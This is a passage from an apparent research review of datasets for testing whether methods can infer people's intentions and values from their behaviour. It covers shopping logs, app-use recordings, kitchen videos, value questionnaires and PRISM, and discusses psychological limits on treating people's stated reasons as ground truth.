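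The questions also differ in that "What are you looking for?" elicits a goal, while "Why did you use this filter?" elicits a rationale. A shopper can truthfully answer the second with "to see cheaper ones" without mentioning that the kettle is a present. The plugin didn't prompt shoppers at the start of a session to say what the shopping was for.

Wang and colleagues also offer a filtered version with 5,856 actions and 207 reasons. It leaves out all scrolling, and with it the answers to the question most directly about goals, so the full version is a better starting point for testing goal inference. The full version also allows more precise estimates. If a method infers about half the reasons correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way with the full version's 604 reasons, compared with about seven with the filtered version's 207. The true margins are wider because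 the same few dozen people supplied all the answers.

To protect shoppers' privacy, the plugin didn't record checkout pages, so the researchers inferred purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now" and "proceed to checkout". Someone who clicked "proceed to checkout", saw the delivery charge and left would still count as a buyer. The researchers also divided the log into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of 78 minutes or a click that suggested a wish to buy, including "add to cart". A shopper who puts two kettles in the cart to compare them may therefore appear in two sessions while pursuing one goal.

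Participants earned $5 for each week in which they completed at least one purchase session and gave at least two reasons, plus $10 for four such weeks in a row. Someone who had bought nothing by Sunday therefore had an incentive to shop for the payment, and probably wouldn't give that reason in the pop-up. The effect may be small, since the researchers recruited people who already used Amazon and expected to buy something soon.

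The researchers gave language models each shopper's earlier reasons as clues and asked them to predict the shopper's next action. The best model, GPT-4.1, predicted the exact action about 22% of the time. The researchers didn't use the reasons to score inference, but the same data could be used that way by hiding a reason, showing a method the pages and clicks, and comparing its explanation with the shopper's.

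### While acting: intentions typed on opening an app

Users stated their own intentions in the real part of *Act2Intention*, although the dataset's personas come from users' past behavior. A smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 people in March and April 2024. Once participants had turned on recording, a box prompted them at every switch between apps to describe briefly what they wanted to do in the new app. The recorder then saved screenshots, taps, swipes and typed text until the next switch.

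The person therefore states the intention moments before most of the actions it labels, so it has less time to go out of date than a plan in Crystal Island. The intention can still change during a single visit to an app. If someone opens a messaging app to answer a friend and ends up planning a holiday, both activities get the same label.

The published labels are edited versions of what people typed. The dataset's makers removed private details and rewrote each statement as a concise task description, such as ordering a latte without ice through a particular app. They say they preserved the meaning, but a statement like "new kettle for my sister, hers broke" could easily have become "buy a kettle", which leaves out the best evidence of what the person cares about.

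The benchmark contains 72,511 intentions, but only 13,149, about 18%, come from people. Language models wrote the other 59,362, and a software agent carried them out on simulated phones. The researchers trained on both kinds but tested only on the intentions from people. They scored each inferred intention by how similar its meaning was to the label's, using a program that converts sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) and compares them. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

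| Model | Score on people also in the training data | Score on ten new people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without training on the benchmark | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on it | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek 7B, trained on it | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on it | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The researchers' "semantic accuracy" measure doesn't classify answers as right or wrong, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the answers were right. All four models are also old.

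Llama lost nearly all of its advantage over the untrained Gemini when tested on new people. For familiar users, the test data were the last fifth of each person's records, so a model could do well partly by having learned that person's routines, such as ordering the same coffee every morning. The scores for new people are therefore a better measure of how well a model infers intentions from actions.

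The models also had to find where one intention ended and the next began. The trained DeepSeek and Qwen models did this perfectly on familiar users, but the task was probably easier than it sounds, because the recorder started a new intention at every app switch and the action descriptions given to the models named the app. The models could find the boundaries by detecting changes in the app name, which wouldn't help them detect a change of purpose within one app.

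Another model wrote these descriptions of what the person had done and why, based on the screenshots. The models being tested therefore received a guess about the purpose of every tap, the kind of guess that Cohen and colleagues discarded.

To understand the low scores, the researchers examined the lowest-scoring quarter of 100 cases in which a model had found the right boundaries. Most of those answers were too general or lacked details, and fewer were plainly wrong. *FC-MIR* points out that one screen recording can fit several intents at different levels of abstraction. The same person can intend both to "order a drink" and to "order a latte without ice". A fair test would need a required level of detail set in advance.

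### After acting: cooks who narrate their own videos

For EPIC-KITCHENS, people wore head-mounted cameras while they cooked and did other chores alone in their own kitchens. *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018) reports that they narrated the videos only after finishing all their recordings, speaking into a hand-held recorder as they watched themselves. The researchers chose this order so that people could go about their day without worrying about labels.

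The researchers asked for a rough first description of the actions, and *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020) reports the same procedure. Participants could use any words and repeat themselves if an action took a long time. They didn't have to say why they were doing anything, so a cook who says "open fridge" and "take milk" may be making tea or checking whether the milk has gone off.

People other than the wearer can also provide this kind of description. For *Ego4D* (2021), a much larger collection of video from head-worn cameras, two annotators independently described each five-minute clip in sentences saying, for example, that the wearer picks up the detergent. The wearer may identify some objects more reliably than an annotator, but has a real advantage only in explaining why they did something.

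*HD-EPIC* (2025) asked participants to pause their kitchen videos at each action and say what they had done, adding why and how "when relevant". About 81% of the narrations are unique sentences, compared with 15% in EPIC-KITCHENS and 22% in Ego4D, but much of the added detail can be about how an action was done rather than why. In one example, the participant describes taking a plate from a pile with the right hand, and in another, from a lower shelf with the left, without saying why they needed a plate. Before using these data to test inference, researchers would have to find the narrations that state a purpose and check whether that purpose was already obvious from the video.

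Narrators also see the outcome before they explain it. Someone who went to the cupboard for salt, got distracted and came back with pepper may watch the video and say "get pepper". Participants in Crystal Island and Act2Intention state what they want before they know whether they will get it, so their failed attempts can still have the right label.

| Data | Size | When people state their intent | What they state | Access |
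|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island | 144 students, 385 stretches of play | Before acting | Goals and planned steps, chosen from lists | No download link in the paper |
| OPeRA | 51 shoppers, 692 sessions, 604 reasons | Just after an action, while still shopping | The reason for one action, or what they are looking for | Hugging Face |
| *Act2Intention*, real part | 90 people, 13,149 intentions | On switching to an app | What they want to do in the app | GitHub |
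| EPIC-KITCHENS | 32 people, 55 hours of video | After all filming | Mostly actions | Public |

### How asking changes what people do

In every dataset in the table except EPIC-KITCHENS, researchers questioned people during the activity. The questions may have changed what people did next.

Psychologists have often tested whether thinking aloud, in which people say whatever is on their minds as they work, changes how well they perform. Across 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, those who thought aloud performed about as well as those who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. *Tell Us What You Really Think* found the same for reasoning questions that have a tempting wrong answer.

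These results don't settle the matter for OPeRA. People thinking aloud are free to say what they like, but OPeRA's pop-ups require people to explain their actions. That makes them more like the studies that directed people to talk about particular things, which did find changes in performance. The thinking-aloud studies also measured how well people did, while a test of value inference depends on what they chose. A shopper who has to justify a click might switch to a kettle that is easier to justify, and the change would not show up as worse performance.

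Stating an intention can also change later behavior, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* describes an experiment in which asking students whether they intended to exercise increased their reported exercise two months later by 12%. In another experiment, questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption a year later by 18%.

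*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found a small average effect, d = 0.24. d is the difference between the average behavior of people who answered the questions and that of people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the behavior follows a bell curve, the average person who answered the questions did more of it than about 59% of the people who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was larger for easy or socially desirable behavior and among students.

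The effect may be even smaller outside such groups. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, an updated review of health studies, found effects of 0.14 for students and 0.05 for everyone else, or about 56% and 52% on the same scale. The largest effect, 0.50 for flossing, came from only 157 people. In a commentary on Wood and colleagues' review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) concluded that the case for using such questions in public health was limited. Rodrigues had led a competing review that reached a different conclusion from Wood's.

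An effect like this would make the labels more accurate and the behavior less typical. A student who has put "read the posters" into a plan may read them because of the plan. Writing the plan down would then make the student's actions fit it better. A method that does well on such data could do worse on players who never made a plan.

The health studies followed people for weeks or months, so their figures don't measure how much a pop-up alters the next ten clicks. Because OPeRA's pop-ups appeared at random times, researchers could estimate this by comparing what shoppers did after similar actions with and without a pop-up. On average, the two groups of actions should differ only in whether a pop-up appeared. The comparison needs a record of every pop-up, including the ones shoppers ignored, because people who stop to answer may differ from those who don't. Act2Intention doesn't allow this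 comparison because its recorder prompted users at every app switch.

### Reasons written by a language model

Since people explain so few of their actions, some researchers have had language models write the missing reasons. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ShopCART, a dataset of 230,965 actions from 31,865 Amazon sessions by 3,526 customers who had agreed to data collection. The customers gave no reasons, so the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet each page and what the customer had done there, along with examples of real shoppers thinking aloud, and had it write a reason.

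The researchers wanted to predict behavior, and the written reasons helped. A small model predicted the next action correctly 16.67% of the time when trained on the actions alone and 17.26% when also trained on the reasons. Its F1 score for predicting whether a session would end in a purchase rose from 26.92% to 33.86%. Lu and colleagues say that the reasons are not meant to reproduce what customers thought, and that they haven't compared them with customers' real reasons. They recommend real think-aloud data for studying why people act as they do.

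Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same technique to OPeRA. In *Customer-R1*, they trained a model on the filtered version of the dataset and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fill in missing reasons. Only 207 of the 5,856 actions had a reason from the shopper. If they filled every gap, about 96% of the reasons came from Claude.

Such reasons can't be used to test inference, because a model guessed them from the behavior. Suppose 100 people click on the cheapest kettle. As in the earlier example, 60 want to save money, 16 need a gift quickly and 24 don't mind which kettle they get. A language model is given the page and the click, and writes "saving money" for all of them. We then use these reasons to compare two methods. One always answers "saving money". The other uses the 16 gift buyers' earlier searches for birthday cards to label them correctly, and answers "saving money"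 for the rest.

| Method | Score against the model's reasons | Score against the true reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "saving money" | 100% | 60% |
| Also recognizes the gift buyers | 84% | 76% |

The test ranks the worse method first, even if the same reasons improve predictions of the next click.

In the generated parts of Act2Intention, a language model wrote the intention first and a software agent then carried it out, so the label doesn't come from the actions. The actions aren't human, though people who judged samples without knowing their source found them fairly realistic, rating the two generated parts 3.91 and 3.55 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for the real part. But training on real records produced inferences closer in meaning to what people had typed than training on either generated part alone.

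*Customer-Agent* (2026) uses a language model to generate long shopping histories, partly because OPeRA's sessions are short and its participants have similar incomes and habits. The model imitates how often OPeRA's shoppers search, click and buy. The histories are useful for testing whether a program can keep track of a long record, but they can't test whether it infers intent correctly, because no real shopper produced them.

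Researchers can train on model-written reasons and still run a valid test if they reserve the reasons that people gave for testing. With OPeRA, they should reserve all of a shopper's answers rather than single answers, so that a method can't do well by learning how a particular person explains things. They should also label who wrote each reason in any copy they publish, because a sentence such as "I want something with good reviews" could come from either a shopper or a language model.

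## Choices paired with value surveys or written reasons

A shopper who explains a click with "I wanted the cheapest one" has stated a goal, but that goal could serve several values. One person buys the cheapest kettle because they hate waste, another because they are saving in case they lose their job, and a third because they send whatever is left over to their mother.

The link is loose in the other direction too. As the psychologist Schwartz (2022) explains, most behavior bears on more than one value, and people act on the trade-off between them. Someone who hates waste may still pay extra for a kettle with a safety switch. A value therefore appears as a tendency across many choices. Suppose that people's dislike of waste has a correlation of r with how cheaply they buy any one item, and that nothing else links their purchases. Its correlation with their average over k purchases is then

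r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

With r = 0.2, one purchase is a poor guide to the value, but the average of 25 purchases correlates with it at about 0.71 if only the value links the purchases. If some of the shoppers were short of money throughout, that also links their purchases, and the correlation will be lower.

Few datasets follow one person through many varied choices. Researchers more often survey people about their values, or ask them to write down their reasons for a choice and then look for values in the text.

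### Nineteen values and 57 questions

Schwartz's theory of values, one of the most widely used, began in 1992 with ten values and now has 19, including tradition, achievement, personal security and care for nature. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* lists their four broad groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement (such as success and power) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature).

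The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values with 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. One describes a woman who thinks it matters to look after nature. Respondents rate how similar they are to each person, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

A value's score is the average of its three answers minus the person's average over all 57 answers. Someone who rates the nature descriptions 5 but averages 4.8 overall scores 0.2 for nature. Someone who rates them 4 but averages 3 scores 1.0, so nature ranks higher among that person's values despite the lower rating. The subtraction corrects for some people's habit of choosing high numbers, but it also hides real differences in how much people care about everything overall. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that some researchers criticize the practice and repeats its own tests with uncorrected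 scores.

Researchers have tested the theory in more than 80 countries, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, though results in China have been inconsistent. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* warns that differences between national averages on an earlier 21-question version may not be meaningful. It is therefore safer to test whether a method ranks one person's values correctly than whether it finds more respect for tradition in one country than in another.

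People may also give answers they think the questioner will approve of. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) says that reliance on self-report has left persistent doubts about whether values influence behavior at all. If a method infers from someone's purchases that they don't care about nature, but they say on the questionnaire that they do, the method may be wrong, or the person may hold a value that doesn't affect their shopping.

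Researchers can look for such mismatches by giving people the questionnaire and recording their choices. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* had participants fill in the questionnaire and answer nine questions about how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. A researcher could infer generosity from the nine choices and compare it with the questionnaire's scores for concern about others. Stanley and colleagues had studied similar choices without independent knowledge of people's motives.

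### What 1,376 people wanted from energy policy

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted citizens about future energy policy. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead, leaving it to residents, or generating energy on a large scale at a few sites. They could then explain why they had given points to an option, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 reasons.

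Four annotators marked the values they found in these reasons and agreed on a list of 18. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how each participant ranked five of the most frequent values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

The points alone don't show which values a participant had in mind, so the researchers first linked values to options. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons given for that option mentioned it. They then compared five ways of producing a ranking.

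Suppose Femke gives 70 points to large-scale generation at a few sites, because it keeps the rest of the landscape open. She gives the other 30 to letting the market decide, because companies and residents can work together. The researchers had linked the first option to cost and landscape, and the second to cost, leadership and cooperation.

| Method | How it works | Femke's ranking |
|---|---|---|
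| Choices alone | Each value gets the points of every option linked to it | Cost (100), landscape (70), leadership and cooperation (30 each), self-determination (0) |
| Reasons alone | Each value gets one point for every reason that mentions it | Landscape and cooperation (1 each), the other three (0) |
| Reasons break ties | If two values tie on choices, one that a reason mentions goes above one that no reason mentions | Cost, landscape, cooperation, leadership, self-determination |
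| Reasons override choices | If an unmentioned value ranks above a mentioned one, it loses its link to the option that the reason was for | Landscape (70), leadership and cooperation (30 each), cost and self-determination (0) |
| Reasons correct each other | If reasons for two options mention different values, and both options had links to both values, each value keeps only the link its reason supports | Same as choices alone, because Femke's two reasons don't clash in this way |

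The last method would change the ranking of someone who mentioned leadership when explaining the municipality option and self-determination when explaining the residents' option. The researchers also tried the last three methods in sequence, starting with the bottom row of the table and finishing with the tie-breaker. For Femke, the sequence ranks landscape first, then cooperation, then leadership, followed by a tie between cost and self-determination.

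The first method is flawed here because all six options were linked to cost-effectiveness. That value therefore received 100 points from everyone and came first, or tied for first, whatever people chose. The two most popular options were linked to all five values, so anyone who gave all their points to those two had a five-way tie.

The override method avoids this by assuming that people who weigh a value when choosing will mention it when explaining their choice. Femke may have thought it too obvious to say that a project shouldn't waste money, but because she didn't say it, the method moves cost from the top of her ranking to the bottom.

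### When the choice and the reason disagree

Conflicts like Femke's were common. Liscio and colleagues found that the rankings from choices alone and reasons alone were 8 apart on average. Their distance measure adds two for every pair of values in opposite order and one for every pair that ties in only one of the rankings. With five values, it runs from 0 to 20, and two unrelated rankings without ties would average 10.

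The researchers describe two possible causes of a conflict between a participant's two rankings. The annotators or a language model may have misread the participant's reason, or the participant may really be inconsistent, perhaps because they don't act on a value they hold. The override method treats both cases the same way, although only the participant can tell which one applies. The researchers therefore propose asking participants about the conflict, starting with those whose rankings differ most.

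The consultation was over, so they could only simulate this. They used the annotators' labels in place of participants' answers and added them in batches to train a language model that finds values in text. Starting with the most inconsistent people worked no better than picking people at random. A likely problem is that people who wrote very little have many ties in their reasons-only ranking, which makes them look inconsistent just because they were brief.

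To compare the five methods, the researchers recruited two evaluators who knew the consultation. The evaluators read a participant's choices and reasons and judged which of two values that participant ranked higher. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in about 27% of them. Both evaluators gave a definite answer in 269 comparisons and agreed on only 122 of these (45%, kappa = 0.247).

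On those 122 comparisons, the combined sequence matched the evaluators about 2.6 times as often as choices alone. Reasons alone did nearly as well, and correcting reasons against each other did slightly worse than choices alone.

The participants never saw the rankings, which limits what we can conclude from this comparison. The evaluators read the same reasons that the methods used, which gave an advantage to methods that rely on reasons. If Femke cares most about cost but never wrote it down, the evaluators and the override method will probably both rank landscape first, which will count as agreement. As with search queries, outsiders' labels are weak evidence of what the person wanted.

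The researchers also picked only pairs of values on which the methods gave different answers. This compares methods efficiently, but these pairs may have been harder than most for the evaluators to judge. The factor of 2.6 also doesn't apply to all pairs.

The results show that written reasons help a program interpret people the way a careful reader would. Liscio and colleagues say the most effective way to find out whether those interpretations are right would be to consult the participants. A future consultation could have people rank the five values after dividing their points, although being asked may shape the ranking.

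### A month of chats and a questionnaire

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people with an average age of about 23 chatted with Day, a bot that posed as a friend. They sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days. Day's instructions didn't mention values, so people mostly talked about work, food, games and friends. Each participant also filled in the 57-question Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is free for academic research. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's chats and filled in the same questionnaire on their behalf, with the participant's own answers as the standard.

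The model gave exactly the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For whole values, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58.

The 63.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. If most people rate most values highly, a program that always answered 5 would do even better, since it would be within one point of every 4, 5 and 6.

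| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Societal security | 54% | 0.08 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 51% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 75% | 0.01 |

Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For self-direction in thought, the model's predictions were within one point for three quarters of the answers, but they barely distinguished people who cared more about this value from those who cared less. The questionnaire may be part of the reason. Participants' answers to its three questions on this value were so inconsistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect consistency) that no method could match them closely.

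The published percentages are all multiples of 1/63, although 20 people answering three questions per value would give 60 answers. The table may include an extra participant or duplicated answers, so small differences between values don't mean much.

The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power, which Yun and colleagues suspect comes from its training data. It also treated private feelings as concern for appearances. One participant had described herself as so shy that she was embarrassed to exist, and the model rated the importance of avoiding shame to her as 6, the highest score. She gave it a 3 and explained that she didn't care much what others thought. The model also treated another person's lunch of cheap kebab as evidence that wealth didn't matter to them.

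A more general mistake was to assume that people don't care about what they don't mention. One participant rated his country's security and stability a 5, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. The override method in the energy study relies on the same assumption, which is riskier in casual chat, where nobody has asked for reasons. People may seldom mention national defense or obeying the law to a friend even if they care about both, so the mistake could lower the scores of some values more than others.

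The model had to give a score and its confidence for every question. The evaluators in the energy study could answer "I do not know", and did so in more than a quarter of their comparisons. Giving a model the same option would separate the values it misjudged from those it had no evidence about.

At the end, participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, one based on their own survey answers and one on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the model's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. One of the five explained that they had misread some of the questions, and another that she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

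The blind choice can reveal faults in the questionnaire, but the two aren't independent. A person who sees themselves as generous will say so in the survey and then pick the chart that shows generosity, whether or not they are generous. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but nobody can check this on the same conversations because the researchers deleted the chats and kept only the code public.

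### Wanting to see a tweet and engaging with it

Social media companies infer what huge numbers of people want. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

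In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the newest-first list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a method that treats time spent as approval would have drawn the wrong conclusion about political tweets, at least according to users' own ratings.

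The dataset contains each person's opinion of about 20 tweets but not which ones they would have clicked, because the extension hid the tweets while it collected them. Twitter's ranking is used as a proxy for engagement, but it reflects the company's predictions as well as the person's habits. A better dataset for testing value inference would record what people click during ordinary use and then ask them about a random sample of the same posts.

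Wanting to see a tweet is also a preference, not a value. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted to see, hostility toward the users' own political side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Someone can want to see insults aimed at their opponents and still rate tolerance highly on a questionnaire.

### PRISM and its follow-up

PRISM pairs people's statements about what they want from AI models with their ratings of the models' responses. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In a survey, participants described their values in their own words and rated how important it was for an AI model to be, for example, factual or creative. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored 68,371 responses. After each conversation, they rated how much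 the same qualities had mattered in their choice of model.

Importance ratings from the survey correlated only weakly with those given after the conversations. The researchers suggest that differences between conversations, models or tasks may be responsible. Another likely reason is that most people gave the same answers in the survey. Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89 out of 100, which makes it hard to distinguish one person from another.

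The self-written descriptions, in which people often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy, may be the most useful part for testing value inference. Researchers could test whether a method can infer a person's description from their conversations. In two of the six conversations, participants had to talk about something that represented their values, so researchers should report results separately by type of conversation. Inferring values from the two conversations with no set theme is a harder and more realistic test.

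Two years later, 530 of these people returned for a new experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They chatted with four models without knowing which was which. One had learned from that participant's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's ratings pooled together. The personal version did better than a generic model and a model given a written profile of the participant, but only marginally better than the pooled version. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like, so high ratings are weak evidence that a model has learned what a particular person wants.

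The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the profiles from the original survey. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models but predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. A comparison with the average alone would have missed this failure.

| Data | Size | Source of what people want or value | Access and status |
|---|---|---|---|
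| Energy consultation | 1,376 people, 3,229 reasons | Participants' written reasons, with annotators' value labels | No download link in the article; collected in 2020 |
| Month-long chats | 20 people, about 3,200 messages | Participants' answers to the 57-question survey | Code on GitHub; chats deleted |
| Twitter comparison | 806 people, about 20 tweets each | Whether each person wanted to see similar tweets | GitHub; collected in February 2023 |
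| PRISM | 1,500 people, 8,011 conversations | Survey ratings and self-written values | GitHub and Hugging Face |
| PRISM follow-up | 530 of the same people, 8,473 conversations | New judgments linked to the original profiles | Released in 2026 |

### Is a general questionnaire the wrong standard?

Schwartz's 19 values don't include thrift, so if a method correctly infers thrift from years of shopping, the questionnaire has no score to check it against. They also don't include leadership in the sense that mattered in Súdwest-Fryslân, where people wanted someone to take charge of the energy supply. The closest survey questions are about wanting to tell others what to do, and a person who wants the municipality to lead may not want to give orders.

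Liscio and colleagues cite critics who consider value questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context. Someone who ranks nature first in general may put cost first when a decision affects their own heating bill. Scoring a method against the questionnaire would then count a correct inference of "cost" as an error.

The case for a general measure is that values are supposed to apply across situations. European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) argues that separate questions about work, religion or politics give a piecemeal picture, and that researchers need to measure the motives behind people's answers to all of them. Someone's concern for the landscape is a priority in one decision rather than a value if it affects only their views on wind turbines.

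The chat study provides some evidence that general questionnaire scores help predict how people would answer particular questions. Participants rated how much a model's answers sounded like them, from 0 to 100%. The questions included what the wealthy owe society and three that each participant had written to get to know a potential friend. Answers based only on a person's 19 questionnaire scores averaged 73%, compared with 77% for answers based on their chats and 51% for answers based on random scores. But people can agree that the rich should share their wealth without giving anything up, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the scores would predict what people do with their own money.

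The objection therefore rules out using the questionnaire to check claims about one decision, but not claims about lasting values. Researchers could check both kinds of claim with the same people. After dividing points among energy policies, residents could rank the values that mattered in that decision, as a standard for the first kind, and fill in the general questionnaire, as a standard for the second. If a method infers that a resident cares about nature in general, it should also be able to predict that resident's choices in another setting, such as how they travel or what they buy.

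## Does a person's stated intent count as ground truth?

Students who put a goal into a plan, shoppers who answer a pop-up and residents who fill in a questionnaire all provide the same kind of label, namely their own word. Treating that word as the correct answer takes several assumptions. Suppose Maya puts the cheapest kettle on a website in her cart and says, "I'm trying to save money." Her statement settles what she was after if four premises hold:

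1. Maya had a definite intention when she acted.
2. She knows what it was.
3. She reports it sincerely.
4. Her words describe the same thing that the inference method is supposed to find.

If all four premises hold, a method that contradicts Maya's stated intent is wrong. If one fails, the method may be right and the label wrong, or both may be right. A remedy for one failure often doesn't fix the others, so it matters which premise is in doubt.

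### Was there anything definite to report?

People often decide to do something long before they do it. If Maya wrote "kettle" on a list on Monday and opened the website on Thursday, her intention existed before any researcher asked about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book yet. The first premise is hard to doubt for plans like these.

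A person's stated intent is easier to doubt when it concerns which of two things they prefer. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, or $2.25.

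People first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the long shot. A method that learned from these people's choices would infer that they prefer the safer bet, while one that learned from their prices would infer that they prefer the long shot.

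Slovic argues that asking for a price draws attention to the prize, because both are in dollars. People start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The same problem arises with more serious questions. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, people compared two road safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one number missing, and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied a choice between the original programs, and only 4% of these implied choices favored the program that saved more lives. A researcher would draw opposite conclusions about how much these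 people valued safety, depending on which question was used.

Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude in their 2006 collection, *The Construction of Preference*, that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022) report in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* that attitudes to risk also reverse depending on how people are asked about them. If Maya had no view about price until the researcher raised it, she may not have thought about saving money until she answered, "I'm trying to save money."

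The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They tested 13 possible objections, including that people behave strangely around psychologists, but the reversals remained. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. People in those markets may have discovered what they wanted, or they may only have learned to give matching answers.

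None of this casts doubt on Maya's shopping list, because Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, careers and surgical treatments. How far the idea extends also depends on what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* argues that if the word means only that context affects a preference, all preferences are constructed. A preference that is constructed in this weaker sense can still be definite at the moment of choice, which is all the first premise requires.

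An intention can also be only partly settled. Maya may have decided to buy a kettle but not how much to spend. Her statement about the kettle is then a good label, but her statement about price may describe an aim she formed while shopping or when the researcher asked. Researchers can check by asking about price in two ways, such as by having her choose between two kettles and then say how much more she would pay for the better one. If her answers conflict, she may have no single preference to infer.

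### What stocking buyers didn't know

A person can have a definite intention and still be wrong about it. In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

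In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs and later named products. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when asked for a reason, they offer whatever cause seems plausible. The best evidence for this comes from a study in which students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Leaving out a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't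 read it predicted nearly the same effect. The readers' reports could therefore have come from a shared theory about what makes a story moving.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, which limits what we can say about how often people make such errors. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

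A more important limit is that these studies tested whether people knew the *causes* of their behavior. The stocking buyers knew that they were trying to find the best pair, but not why the pair on the right looked best. An older experiment by Norman Maier separates goals from causes even more clearly. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning, but all of them could have told an observer that they wanted to tie the cords.

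The evidence therefore casts much more doubt on stated rationales than on stated goals. A shopper who says "I'm looking for good stockings" can still be believed, but "I chose this pair because the knit is finer" is unreliable, at least as an account of what caused the choice. This is a bigger problem for a dataset like OPeRA, which mostly asks shoppers why they took a particular action, than for one that asks what they are trying to do.

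A common defense of verbal reports accepts this criticism but limits the questions that researchers should ask. People who think aloud only have to voice what is already on their minds, while people who explain an earlier choice have to reconstruct it and may fill gaps with theories. Nisbett and Wilson's question about position was even harder to answer, because no individual buyer could observe an effect that appeared only when the researchers counted many people's choices.

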